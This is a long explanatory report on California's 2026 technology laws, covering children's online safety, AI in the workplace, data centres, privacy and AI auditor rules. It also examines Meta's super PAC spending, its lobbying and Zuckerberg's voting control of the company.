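The chatbot bill was one of 13 on children and technology that Newsom signed that week. AB 1709, by Democratic Assembly member Josh Lowenthal, affects Facebook and Instagram most directly. It requires social media companies either to stop offering users under 16 "addictive" features, such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying videos, or to keep those users off their platforms. The law also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission. It goes much further than the previous year's warning labels, which left the product unchanged.

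The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, calling it "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed." It argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a social media ban for children under 16 and cut them off from useful information. The law lets companies keep younger users if they remove those features. But a company that earns its money from the time people spend scrolling may decide that a separate product for 14-year-olds isn't worth building, in which case the law would have the effect the foundation predicted.

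AB 1709 works only if platforms know which users are under 16. Starting in 2027, they will get this information from the age signals required by AB 1043, which Meta supported, because one of that law's age brackets begins at 16. Another of the 13 new laws expands and revises the state's age-checking rules.

Two more laws in the package increase the legal risk for platforms. AB 2 makes social media companies financially liable if they fail to protect children from harm, according to Jocelyn Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*. Penalties in the package run as high as $1 million per child. AB 226 repeals the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which NetChoice had fought in court, and replaces it with similar but stricter rules on children's data. It appears to be the law that CalMatters describes as stopping businesses from demanding a child's data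 as a condition of using a service. Wiener also reported on SB 867, which matters less to social media companies. It temporarily bans toys with companion chatbots for children under 16.

Newsom signed these bills about a month after Meta settled a case on the same subject. A coalition of states, including California, had accused the company of knowingly damaging teenagers' mental health through features such as infinite scrolling. In August 2026, as the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion, to limit "likes" on underage users' accounts, and to stop sending them notifications during school hours, among other changes.

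The maximum payment is 850 times the $20 million that Meta gave its California committee, so even a small change in the company's legal liability could be worth more than everything it spent on state elections. The settlement also made it harder to argue in September that limits on these features were unworkable, since Meta had just accepted some.

### Work and automated decisions

Unions had the broadest legislative agenda on AI of any group in Sacramento. By September they were asking Newsom to sign nine bills. The cosponsors included the state labour federation, the Teamsters, the California Nurses Association and SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters. Johnson reported that Newsom signed seven of the bills and vetoed two.

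The best known was SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026," by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss a worker. The state labour federation sponsored it. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and argued that the bill's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make it hard for employers to comply.

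Newsom had used almost the same argument when he vetoed SB 7, the previous version, in 2025. According to the CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, he called its restrictions "overly broad" and said it burdened employers who used "even the most innocuous tools." He also wanted to see how well existing regulations worked first. The association's summary of SB 7 also covered hiring and pay, whereas WilmerHale and the governor's office describe SB 947 mainly in terms of discipline and dismissal, so the new law may be narrower. Newsom signed it even though the Chamber still considered it too broad.

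He signed three other workplace bills from the federation's list the same day, 30 September. SB 951 requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. AB 1331, by Sade Elhawary, and AB 1883, by Isaac Bryan, restrict workplace surveillance. The Governor of California's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), listed a ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms among the new protections.

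These laws affect Meta as they do every other large employer in the state, not as a social network or AI developer. SB 951 could still be awkward for a technology company, because one that tells investors AI lets it operate with fewer people would have to say the same in its layoff notices.

Both vetoed bills would have protected health-care workers. Newsom signed two other bills. One lets doctors and other licensed providers use their own judgement when an AI tool makes a recommendation. The other requires developers of such tools to take reasonable steps against bias. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, welcomed the signings but said the unions still had work to do on health care. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that software there scored her for empathy and that her hoarse voice caused her trouble with it. She called the new laws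 "a big win for us" despite the vetoes.

### Data centres

Data centres are the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They use large amounts of electricity, and many also use water for cooling. When a utility builds new lines or substations to connect one, it can recover the cost through the rates that all its customers pay. If the data centre then closes or uses less power than its owner forecast, households and other businesses may be left paying for equipment they never needed.

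Legislators tried to regulate data centres' electricity and water use in 2025 and achieved very little. One bill would originally have given data centres their own electricity rate, but the final version only required the state's utility regulator to write a report, due too late to help the Legislature in 2026. Matthew Freedman, a consumer advocate on utility rates, called that result "toothless" in a story carried by LAist. The same story noted that California depends on the industry for revenue, with a handful of technology companies paying more than $5 billion in income tax withholding alone. Newsom also vetoed a 2025 bill that would have required data centres to disclose their water use.

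By the summer of 2026, polls showed voters turning sharply against data centres, and some communities were moving to ban or pause new ones. The Legislature passed seven bills in the last days of the session. Liou (2026) reported in *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom* that they included proposals from Assembly members Diane Papan and Bauer-Kahan on disclosing water and energy use. Bauer-Kahan's bill requires owners or operators to tell the state energy commission how much power they consume and generate and how loud their sites are (Brechner News, 2026). She argued that California did not know how many data centres it had, where they were or how much energy they used. Rachel Becker (2026) reported in *Newsom already said no to data centers disclosing water use once* that legislators sent Newsom two bills on water after he had rejected one.

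Electricity costs required more bargaining. On 28 August, three days before the deadline, lawmakers announced a compromise that Newsom had helped negotiate on two bills. It avoided a statewide moratorium on data-centre construction. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised data-centre developers to prepare to pay more of the costs, commit to buying power for longer and accept terms that protect other customers if a project grows slowly or leaves. Both houses passed the bills on 31 August.

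Newsom signed all seven data-centre bills on 21 September. Together, they require operators to disclose water use, pay for upgrades to the electricity grid and undergo additional environmental review (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) called the signings a pivot from his earlier vetoes in the face of growing public anger.

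Technology companies had argued that the bills would stifle innovation and competition. *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center Backlash*, a CalMatters investigation published by San Jose Inside, found no direct lobbying on data centres by Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI in that session's disclosure filings. Business groups, which Freedman described as a "mouthpiece for the tech industry," opposed the bills on the industry's behalf. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group had spent more than $100,000 on lobbying that covered these and other bills. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had spent about $60,000 on its opposition, CalMatters reported.

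When a trade group lobbies for many companies, outsiders cannot tell how much each one cared about a particular bill. The sums were also small compared with the cost of a data centre, and the bills passed anyway. Federal preemption might not help the industry much, because Trump's order told his advisers to leave most state laws on data centres in place.

### Privacy

The Legislature gave businesses one clear benefit on privacy with SB 690, which ends the private right to sue under the "pen register" and "trap and trace" provisions of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law. Those provisions cover devices that record the numbers or addresses a person communicates with but not what the person says. Lawyers had begun to use them against ordinary websites that track their visitors, under a law that lets people sue for $5,000 per violation.

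An earlier version of SB 690 would have exempted tracking for any "commercial business purpose" from much more of the Act. The final law still lets people sue under the Act's other provisions, but it should help companies that place tracking software on their sites, including the many that use the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' activity to Meta for advertising.

SB 923, by contrast, expands Californians' right to have their personal information deleted. They could already ask a business to delete information it had collected from them, and they can now also ask it to delete information collected about them from other sources. This is a substantial change for an advertising company like Meta, which gets much of its information about people from other websites, apps and advertisers. AB 883 tightens a parallel system for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with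 whom they have no direct relationship. Brokers must now check the state's list of deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45.

### How the new audit system works

SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits of frontier models, but SB 53 left that requirement out. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate the auditors and mostly leave the question of which companies need an audit to other laws. Both bills concern a "covered AI audit," an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

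AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets the conditions for entering the business. The state's Government Operations Agency must open an online registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody outside the registry may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the auditors' duties:

- They must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law.
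- They may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in its audit.
- They must refuse the work if a financial, business or other tie could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
- They may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

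SB 813, by McNerney, creates a more demanding status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who can assess AI risks and decide how to measure them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must write the criteria for this status by 1 January 2028, after hearing from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants must show the agency their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. Once approved, they must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status, for example after a conflict of interest or a cybersecurity lapse.

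The company being assessed may pay for the assessment at normal market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, though an auditor who hopes for repeat business still has a reason not to disappoint the client, as in financial auditing.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. An audit may help a company that is later sued over harm from its AI, because a court can treat an audit performed to one of the law's standards as relevant evidence, though the audit does not decide the case.

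Other laws may make covered audits compulsory. SB 1119 already requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and those audits seem to fit the definition of a covered audit. If they do, Meta will have to use a registered auditor for them from 2029. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system with more mandatory audits. Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

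#### How amendments changed the two bills

SB 813 originally offered AI companies a much larger reward, immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by their certified models and applications. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify them, and only intentional misconduct would have ended the protection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). The committee's analysts gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system but still put its cars on the road. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued. The analysts also warned that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards.

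Consumer lawyers and children's advocates opposed the immunity. More surprisingly, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the whole bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records some of their reasons. The Chamber of Commerce thought that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers and that terms such as "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet wanted the state to rely on established international standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, had the support of a group of academics and civil society experts.

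The bill then changed repeatedly:

1. In April 2025 the Judiciary Committee reduced the immunity to a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. It approved the bill 10 to 0.
2. By January 2026 McNerney had removed the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Appropriations Committee approved this version 5 to 2, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). The full Senate passed it 31 to 7 on 27 January, as FastDemocracy's *SB 813* records.
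3. A later version would have given the commission's work to the e-Safety Advisory Commission if AB 1709 passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained.
4. The final version dropped the AI commission and gave its remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 37 to 0 on 30 August.

AI companies therefore lost a legal protection against lawsuits but also avoided a new regulator. The unanimous vote suggests that the final version required little of anyone.

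AB 1405 also became weaker. The Assembly passed it in June 2025 with 62 votes, according to FastDemocracy's page on the bill, *Artificial intelligence*. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee in August to oppose it, and the committee shelved it two weeks later. When legislators revived the bill in 2026, they delayed the start of registration from 2027 to 2029. They also removed two 12-month waiting periods, one before an auditor could take a job with a client after an audit and one before an auditor could audit a former employer. The final law relies on its general rule about impaired independence and bans job negotiations only during the audit.

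Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the alliance still objected, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were unfinished, which would further fragment the rules. SB 813 partly addresses this complaint by requiring the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and to accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. OpenAI supported both bills and called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The Omidyar Network (2026), which funds work on technology and society, also supported both bills.

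Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had less than four months left in office, so he was leaving much of the work to his successor, who will also control the agency that chooses the auditors.

### The bills by outcome

The table includes the ballot measures because they shaped the chatbot law.

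| Outcome | Bill or measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Became law | SB 1119 | Child-safety audits for companion chatbots, and a right to sue |
| Became law | AB 1709 (Lowenthal) | No "addictive" social media features for users under 16 |
| Became law | AB 2 | Financial liability for platforms that fail to protect children |
| Became law | AB 226 | Stricter replacement for the 2022 law on children's data |
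| Became law | SB 947 (McNerney) | No dismissal or discipline based solely on automated systems |
| Became law | SB 951, AB 1331 (Elhawary), AB 1883 (Bryan) | Disclosure of layoffs caused by AI, and limits on workplace surveillance |
| Became law | Seven data-centre bills | Water disclosure, payment for grid upgrades and environmental review |
| Became law | SB 923, AB 883 | Wider deletion rights and tighter rules for data brokers |
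| Became law, in a narrower form | SB 690 | No private lawsuits under the "pen register" provisions |
| Became law, weakened | SB 813 (McNerney) | Voluntary assessments, with no AI commission |
| Became law, weakened | AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) | Auditor registry delayed to 2029, without 12-month waiting periods |
| Vetoed | Two union-backed bills | Protections for health-care workers against AI |
| Stalled | Ballot measures by Common Sense Media and OpenAI | Merged in January 2026 and put on hold in February |

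## Where the $65 million went and who controls it

Meta gave its first two committees $65 million in 2025. By the end of August 2026, as California legislators were passing the last of that year's technology bills, the committees had returned $25 million. META California, the state-only committee, kept most of its share and spent about $1.2 million on the race for governor.

### What the $65 million includes

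CalMatters dates Meta's first payment, $20 million to META California, to July 2025, several weeks before the company announced the committee on 26 August. The second, $45 million to the multi-state American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), followed in late September. Meta therefore reserved only $20 million, or 31 per cent of the total, for California.

In the opening that AllSides reproduces, Politico reported that Meta had put $65 million into two super PACs to help elect state candidates it considered supportive of "the AI and tech industry in California." This wording could easily mislead a reader into thinking that Meta would spend the whole sum in California.

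The New York Times also reported a total of $65 million, but spread across four super PACs, according to Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. The two newspapers were describing mostly the same money, so adding their totals would count most of it twice. The two extra committees are Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. An earlier version of Meta's web page on its political activity named only META California and ATEP, as "newly formed" organisations. A later version lists all four as 527 organisations, which are tax-exempt political groups.

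Meta's payments to META California and ATEP add up to $65 million, but its total may be slightly higher, depending on who funded the two newer committees, Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. If ATEP passed on some of its money, their funds are part of the $65 million, but if Meta paid them directly, it gave about $3.5 million more, based on the committees' first known receipts of $2.75 million for Forge the Future and $750,000 for Making Our Tomorrow. Texas Scorecard, a news site, found in Texas filings that Forge the Future had received $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026, which suggests that Meta paid directly.

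### What META California spent

META California reportedly began 2026 with about $19.7 million, so it had used only about $300,000 in its first months. When Politico reported on the filings in February, Meta had not ruled out taking part in the governor's race, according to TechStory. By mid-October the committee had spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee and a former state attorney general, according to Anastasakos's summary of a report in The New York Times. That is about 30 times the $39,200 one donor could give Becerra's own campaign for a single election, but only 6 per cent of the money Meta had given the committee.

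Some of this spending may date from May. That month, The American Prospect (2026), a progressive magazine, reported that Meta had put $950,000 into a committee supporting Becerra as the June primary approached. Steyer for Governor, the campaign of rival candidate Tom Steyer, gave the same figure in *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*. Both attributed the money to Meta but did not specify whether it came from META California or the company's own account.

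If the $950,000 came from META California, it is probably part of the $1.2 million, and the committee spent roughly $250,000 more on Becerra at some other time. If Meta paid it separately, the company and its committee together spent about $2.15 million to help him. The lower total is more likely because reporters often describe META California's money as Meta's, but the published figures are consistent with either.

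META California's officers control the message when the PAC buys its own advertisements, but if they give to a committee that other people run, they choose only the candidate. The American Prospect's description of a "pro-Becerra PAC" suggests that Meta gave at least the $950,000 to a committee of this kind.

Subtracting the $1.2 million for Becerra and a $3 million refund to Meta from META California's balance at the start of the year leaves about $15.5 million, the most it could have held in mid-October if nobody gave it more. The calculation leaves out staff, consultants and any other spending in 2026, as well as the last two weeks before the election, when campaigns typically spend heavily.

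META California therefore spent at least $1.2 million by November 2026. The published accounts do not show the final total or whether the committee spent anything on legislative races.

Meta helped fund legislative campaigns through California Leads, a committee it financed with Google. If Meta paid California Leads from its own account, that money was in addition to the $20 million. If META California made the payments, they were part of the $20 million, and adding the two committees' totals would count that money twice.

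### First spending in Texas and Illinois

Forge the Future Project reported no income or spending for the last weeks of 2025. It then received $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million between January and March 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, which is based on Internal Revenue Service (IRS) filings. That left about $1.4 million at the end of March.

Most of the spending was in Texas. Before the state's March primary, Forge the Future spent more than $1.2 million on advertising, mail and voter outreach for Republican candidates, Texas Scorecard reported. The committee spent about $495,000 of that supporting Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, nearly 40 per cent of its spending on particular candidates. It also gave substantial support to several candidates for the Texas Senate.

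The Texas comptroller collects the state's taxes and certifies large data centres for a sales-tax exemption, but does not write AI laws. Meta owns data-centre campuses in the state. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that state and local officials had clashed over whether to regulate data-centre development, partly because Texas is short of water. The paper expected the issue to be prominent when the Texas Legislature met in 2027. Meta's interest in these races may therefore have had as much to do with its data centres as with rules for its AI models.

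In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow supported four Democrats in primaries for the state House. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, on the investment site Rallies, put the committee's early advertising at $340,000. About $142,000 of that supported Paul Kendrick and $106,000 supported Adam Braun. The remaining $92,000 or so supported Aja Kearney and Jaime Andrade, the only incumbent of the four. Illinois legislators were due to consider taxes on social media, a two-year halt to incentives for data centres, and limits on the algorithms that choose what minors see.

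These sums are small by Californian standards, but an Illinois House district has only about 109,000 residents, less than a quarter as many as a California Assembly district. A committee in a California Assembly race would have to spend more than $600,000 to match what Making Our Tomorrow spent per resident to support Kendrick.

Separate committees for each party make sense in Texas and Illinois because both states hold party primaries, and a Republican voter may distrust advertising from a group that also promotes Democrats. In California's top-two primary, all voters receive the same ballot, so one committee can more easily support candidates from both parties.

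### The refunds of summer 2026

ATEP had reportedly spent about $329,000 by the end of 2025, less than 1 per cent of its $45 million. It returned $22 million to Meta in two payments in July and August 2026, and META California returned $3 million in August. The table shows what the available reports and filings establish about each committee. The spending figures have different end dates, so they cannot be added into a campaign total.

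| Committee | Known contributions | Returned to Meta | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | $20 million in July 2025 | $3 million | About $1.2 million for Becerra by mid-October 2026 |
| ATEP | $45 million in September 2025 | $22 million | About $329,000 by the end of 2025 |
| Forge the Future Project | $2.75 million in January–March 2026 | None reported | $1.36 million by 31 March 2026 |
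| Making Our Tomorrow | $750,000 before the Illinois primary | None reported | About $340,000 on early advertising |

The refunds reduced Meta's contribution to the first two committees from $65 million to $40 million. ATEP gave back almost half of its money and META California gave back 15 per cent, so California's share of the total rose from 31 to about 43 per cent, even though the amount for the state fell to $17 million. Meta was cutting back mainly on its plans for other states.

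A Meta spokesperson told The New York Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and would not explain further, according to Anastasakos. Meta may have given the committees more than they could use. Texas and California had already held their primaries, which may be the only elections a donor can influence in safe districts. Or the company may have decided that its campaign was drawing too much hostility, or wanted the money for something else.

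They also did not end Meta's ability to spend, because the committees still had millions of dollars and the company could contribute again at any time before the election. The published totals only partly show what Meta did in other states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, counted $1.9 million in spending by the Texas and Illinois committees and described ATEP and META California as "dormant." That description does not fit META California, which supported Becerra, and ATEP may have become more active after the count.

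### Who runs the committees

META California's principal officers are Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, both vice presidents of public policy at Meta, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. Rice has also spoken for Meta's political spending outside California, announcing ATEP and explaining its purpose to the press.

ATEP relies on outside consultants from both parties. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads it, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, helps manage it, Quartz reported. The New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired Baker ahead of the 2024 election to help him improve relations with Republican officials. Hilltop gives the committee similar expertise with Democrats, who control the legislatures in states such as Illinois.

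California's rules on independent spending allow Meta employees to run META California, because a super PAC must be independent of the candidates it helps but not of its donors. Rice can therefore discuss the committee's plans with Meta's lobbyists, who know which legislators have supported or opposed the company's positions.

Meta's head of global policy oversees all the company's political activity, including lobbying and contributions, according to Meta's web page. Staff from the policy, communications and legal departments help with some decisions. A board committee made up entirely of independent directors supervises the company's policy on political contributions, but the page does not describe directors approving individual candidates.

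### Zuckerberg's voting control

Zuckerberg controls Meta because he owns nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares, the kind that trade on the stock exchange, carry one vote each.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 14, each with ten votes, and the other 86 have one vote each. The founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62 per cent, and can win any ordinary shareholder vote alone.

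At most public companies, shareholders who dislike the company's political spending can try to replace the directors or pass a resolution asking for a change. At Meta, neither can succeed if Zuckerberg votes against it. The independent directors who supervise the contributions policy also need his votes to keep their seats, so they can question a decision or resign over it but have little means of overruling him for long.

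The Verge, quoted in FeedBagel's *Meta Creates California Super PAC to Influence AI Industry Politics*, concluded that Zuckerberg had "essentially created his own personal California super PAC." Tech Oversight, a campaign group that opposes the large technology companies, similarly described the committee in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* as Zuckerberg's "personal campaign ATM," funded from "Meta's checkbook" instead of his own fortune.

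The Verge contrasted him with Elon Musk, who spent more than $235 million of his own money supporting Republicans in 2024 through super PACs he controlled. When Meta spends money, its other shareholders bear most of the cost. In the simplified example above, the founder controls all the money the company gives to a political committee but bears only 14 cents of each dollar as an owner.

Still, Zuckerberg's control of Meta does not show that he personally chose to support Becerra, Hancock or anyone else. Meta says its executives' and directors' political preferences do not influence its contributions. Outsiders cannot check that, but the company's interests explain the known spending better than Zuckerberg's party loyalties do. Meta's committees supported Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois, and legislators in both states were considering measures that could cost the company money.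 Zuckerberg's voting power matters mainly because other shareholders could do little to stop the committees from following his interests if they diverged from the company's.

### What a company can do alone

Technology companies often pool their political money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports the AI industry, has received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, among others. Donors to such a group share the cost but have to agree on what it should do, so it is likely to concentrate on aims they all support.

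A committee with one corporate donor doesn't have to avoid offending other corporate donors. *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, a Verge article reposted by aggregoctt, pointed out that Meta could even attack candidates who welcome AI if they favour its competitors. A shared committee would have trouble doing that, because those competitors might be among its donors.

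Meta's interests differ from its rivals' most clearly on age checks. Meta wants laws like Utah's, which require app stores to check ages and obtain a parent's consent. That duty falls mostly on Apple and Google, so Google has little reason to help elect legislators who would impose it. This limits what Meta can do through California Leads, but META California could support such legislators without Google's agreement.

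Open models were another example in 2024, when SB 1047, the vetoed AI safety bill, threatened Meta more than its rivals. With its own committee, Meta could have looked for candidates who opposed liability for open models, even if they would accept strict rules for closed ones.

The known spending does not show Meta using its committees against rivals. The accounts from Texas and Illinois and the reports on Becerra all describe support for candidates. Steyer's campaign claimed that Meta's $950,000 was also meant to "tear down" Steyer, but he had proposed new taxes on AI and large technology companies, so Meta had reason to oppose him whether or not he favoured its competitors.

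Sole control also gives a company more flexibility. Meta could change its plans in the summer of 2026 without negotiating with other donors, and recover $25 million it had already paid. By comparison, Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, but the network kept what he and others had already given.

Acting alone has drawbacks too. Meta pays the full cost of electing a legislator whose votes may help every technology company in the state, so it has a reason to use shared committees for common aims and save its own for matters where its interests differ from other companies'. Its name also becomes part of the campaign because it appears on every META California advertisement. Within hours, Steyer's campaign attacked Becerra over the $950,000, linking it to Meta's announcement that it was laying off 8,000 employees. A contribution through a committee with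 many donors would have been harder to turn into an attack on one company.

### How Meta says it chooses candidates

Rice said ATEP would support state candidates who welcome AI development, back the country's technology industry and "defend American tech leadership," as quoted in Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation*. META California similarly supports candidates of any party who favour AI and oppose strict regulation, according to Fox Business. Meta says on its web page that it uses the four 527 organisations to help candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities."

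These criteria are too general to predict whom the committees will support. Almost any candidate in California can claim to champion the technology industry, including legislators who voted for SB 53, the AI safety law that Meta called a positive step. Meta has not said which votes would disqualify a candidate, or how it weighs AI against children's safety and data centres, so sitting legislators have to guess how their votes will affect whether it supports or opposes them.

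Meta is more specific about how it chooses recipients for Meta PAC, a separate committee that gives to federal candidates, who cannot accept company money. The committee considers how far a candidate agrees with Meta's policies and business interests, whether Meta has a large presence in the state or district, and whether the candidate could work on issues that matter to Meta. It also considers political balance and the interests of employees and shareholders. The same factors would explain much of the state spending, particularly in Texas, where Meta has data centres, but Meta does not say that its four state committees use them.

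Meta PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, with 46 per cent going to Democrats and 52 per cent to Republicans, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta put about 98 times that amount into its first two state committees in 2025 alone. This comparison covers only Meta PAC's gifts to sitting members and leaves out federal lobbying.

Meta also states that it makes no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return." Tiffany Muller, president of End Citizens United, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, told The Texas Tribune that AI-aligned super PACs "are expecting a return on that investment." The two statements may be compatible, because Meta can avoid asking a candidate for a particular vote and still expect the people it helps elect to make decisions that suit its business. That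 expectation is the stated reason for the committees, and it is lawful under the court rulings that permit super PACs.

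## Lobbying, donations and payments at officials' request

In 2025 Meta also spent about $11 million in California outside its own super PACs. It paid for lobbying, funded another election committee with Google, gave money to sitting legislators and the state Democratic Party, and supported charities at the request of elected officials. A super PAC may not coordinate its campaigning with candidates, but most of these other kinds of spending depend on direct contact with politicians.

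### What CalMatters counted

Most of the figures come from a CalMatters analysis that Piedmont Exedra republished. It found that major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million in 2025 on campaign contributions, lobbying and donations to nonprofits at officials' request. Meta accounted for nearly $30 million of that. Meta's figure includes the $20 million for META California, according to a CalMatters summary (2026), so adding the two would count that money twice. It cannot include the $45 million for ATEP, which is more than the total for all the companies.

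| Route | Meta's spending in 2025 | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| META California | $20 million | None |
| California Leads | $5 million | None |
| California Democratic Party | $150,000 | $49,000 a year to the account that funds candidates |
| 20 sitting legislators | At most $118,000 | $5,900 per candidate per election |
| Lobbying | At least $4.6 million | None |
| Payments at officials' request | $1,245,000 | None |

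Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 committees. META California received $20 million of that and California Leads received $5 million, while the other 42 shared the small remainder. The $5 million for California Leads in 2025 must have come from Meta's own account, because META California still held about $19.7 million at the end of the year.

The committee contributions and lobbying add up to at least $29.6 million, which fits the published total. The payments at officials' request would raise the sum to about $30.9 million, so CalMatters seems to have left them out of Meta's total. Either amount is small for Meta, whose annual revenue of $201 billion amounts to $30.9 million about every 80 minutes.

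### Lobbying

A company's lobbyists, who may be employees or work for an outside firm, meet legislators and their staff, suggest amendments and testify at hearings. Through amendments, a company can try to change a definition or a deadline in a bill it cannot stop. Once a bill has passed, lobbyists can press the governor to sign or veto it.

Meta's $4.6 million was far more than it had spent in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. It spent about $1.6 million in the two-year 2019–20 session, according to Herbets's investigation for the news service The Center Square, *Newsom asked; donors gave $347 million*.

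Meta probably spent much of its 2025 lobbying money in the second half of the year. Wu (2025) reported in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* that technology companies spent $2.5 million or more on lobbying from January to June. Meta and Google alone spent over $8 million in the full year. The two counts may not cover the same companies, but a late increase would make sense because legislators were finishing SB 53 and the children's chatbot bill in late summer, and Newsom acted on them in September and October.

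Companies must report their total lobbying costs every quarter but not how much they spent on each bill, as Ortiz and Johnson (2026) explained in *The Data Center Backlash Is Here*. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company for that breakdown. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric, for example, spent $2.86 million on lobbying between April and June 2026 and told the reporters that less than 5 per cent of it concerned data centres. Meta's total likewise doesn't show how much it spent on AI, privacy, children's safety or anything else.

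#### Trade associations

Meta also lobbies through associations. Its list of groups for 2025 includes the California Chamber of Commerce, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, TechNet, the Data Center Coalition, CCIA and NetChoice. CCIA and NetChoice asked Newsom to veto several of that year's technology bills. The Chamber, the Leadership Group and the Data Center Coalition all opposed data-centre bills in 2026, so Meta was represented in that dispute, although filings showed no direct lobbying by the company.

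Meta's list gives no amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the associations' work the company pays for. Meta also cautions that membership does not mean it endorses everything a group does, and NetChoice did oppose AB 1043, the age-signal bill that Meta supported.

#### Lobbying in 2026

Spending on lobbying in Sacramento kept growing in 2026. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* (2026) found that clients of all kinds paid outside firms $93.4 million between April and June, 12 per cent more than in the previous quarter and the most since its counts began in 2023. The figure excludes lobbyists whom companies employ directly, so the total was higher.

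Ortiz and Johnson's review of the first half of 2026 gave totals for several companies but not for Meta, so it does not show whether Meta kept up its record pace. Amazon spent more than $500,000 on 33 bills in those six months, and Anthropic spent nearly $90,000.

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. That is more than it spent on lobbying in Sacramento in all of 2025. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million in Washington and had 89 lobbyists there, according to Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Sacramento therefore remained a secondary target for Meta's lobbyists even in a record year. But Meta put more election money into California than into federal races, partly because companies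 may not give to federal candidates.

### Gifts to legislators and the Democratic Party

In August 2025, a month after funding META California, Meta gave up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. The Legislature was then entering the last weeks of its 2025 session. Such gifts help Meta's lobbyists stay on good terms with legislators who will vote on bills that affect the company. They are too small to decide a race in which outside groups may spend $1 million, but an incumbent who expects to win easily can still use the money, for example to discourage challengers.

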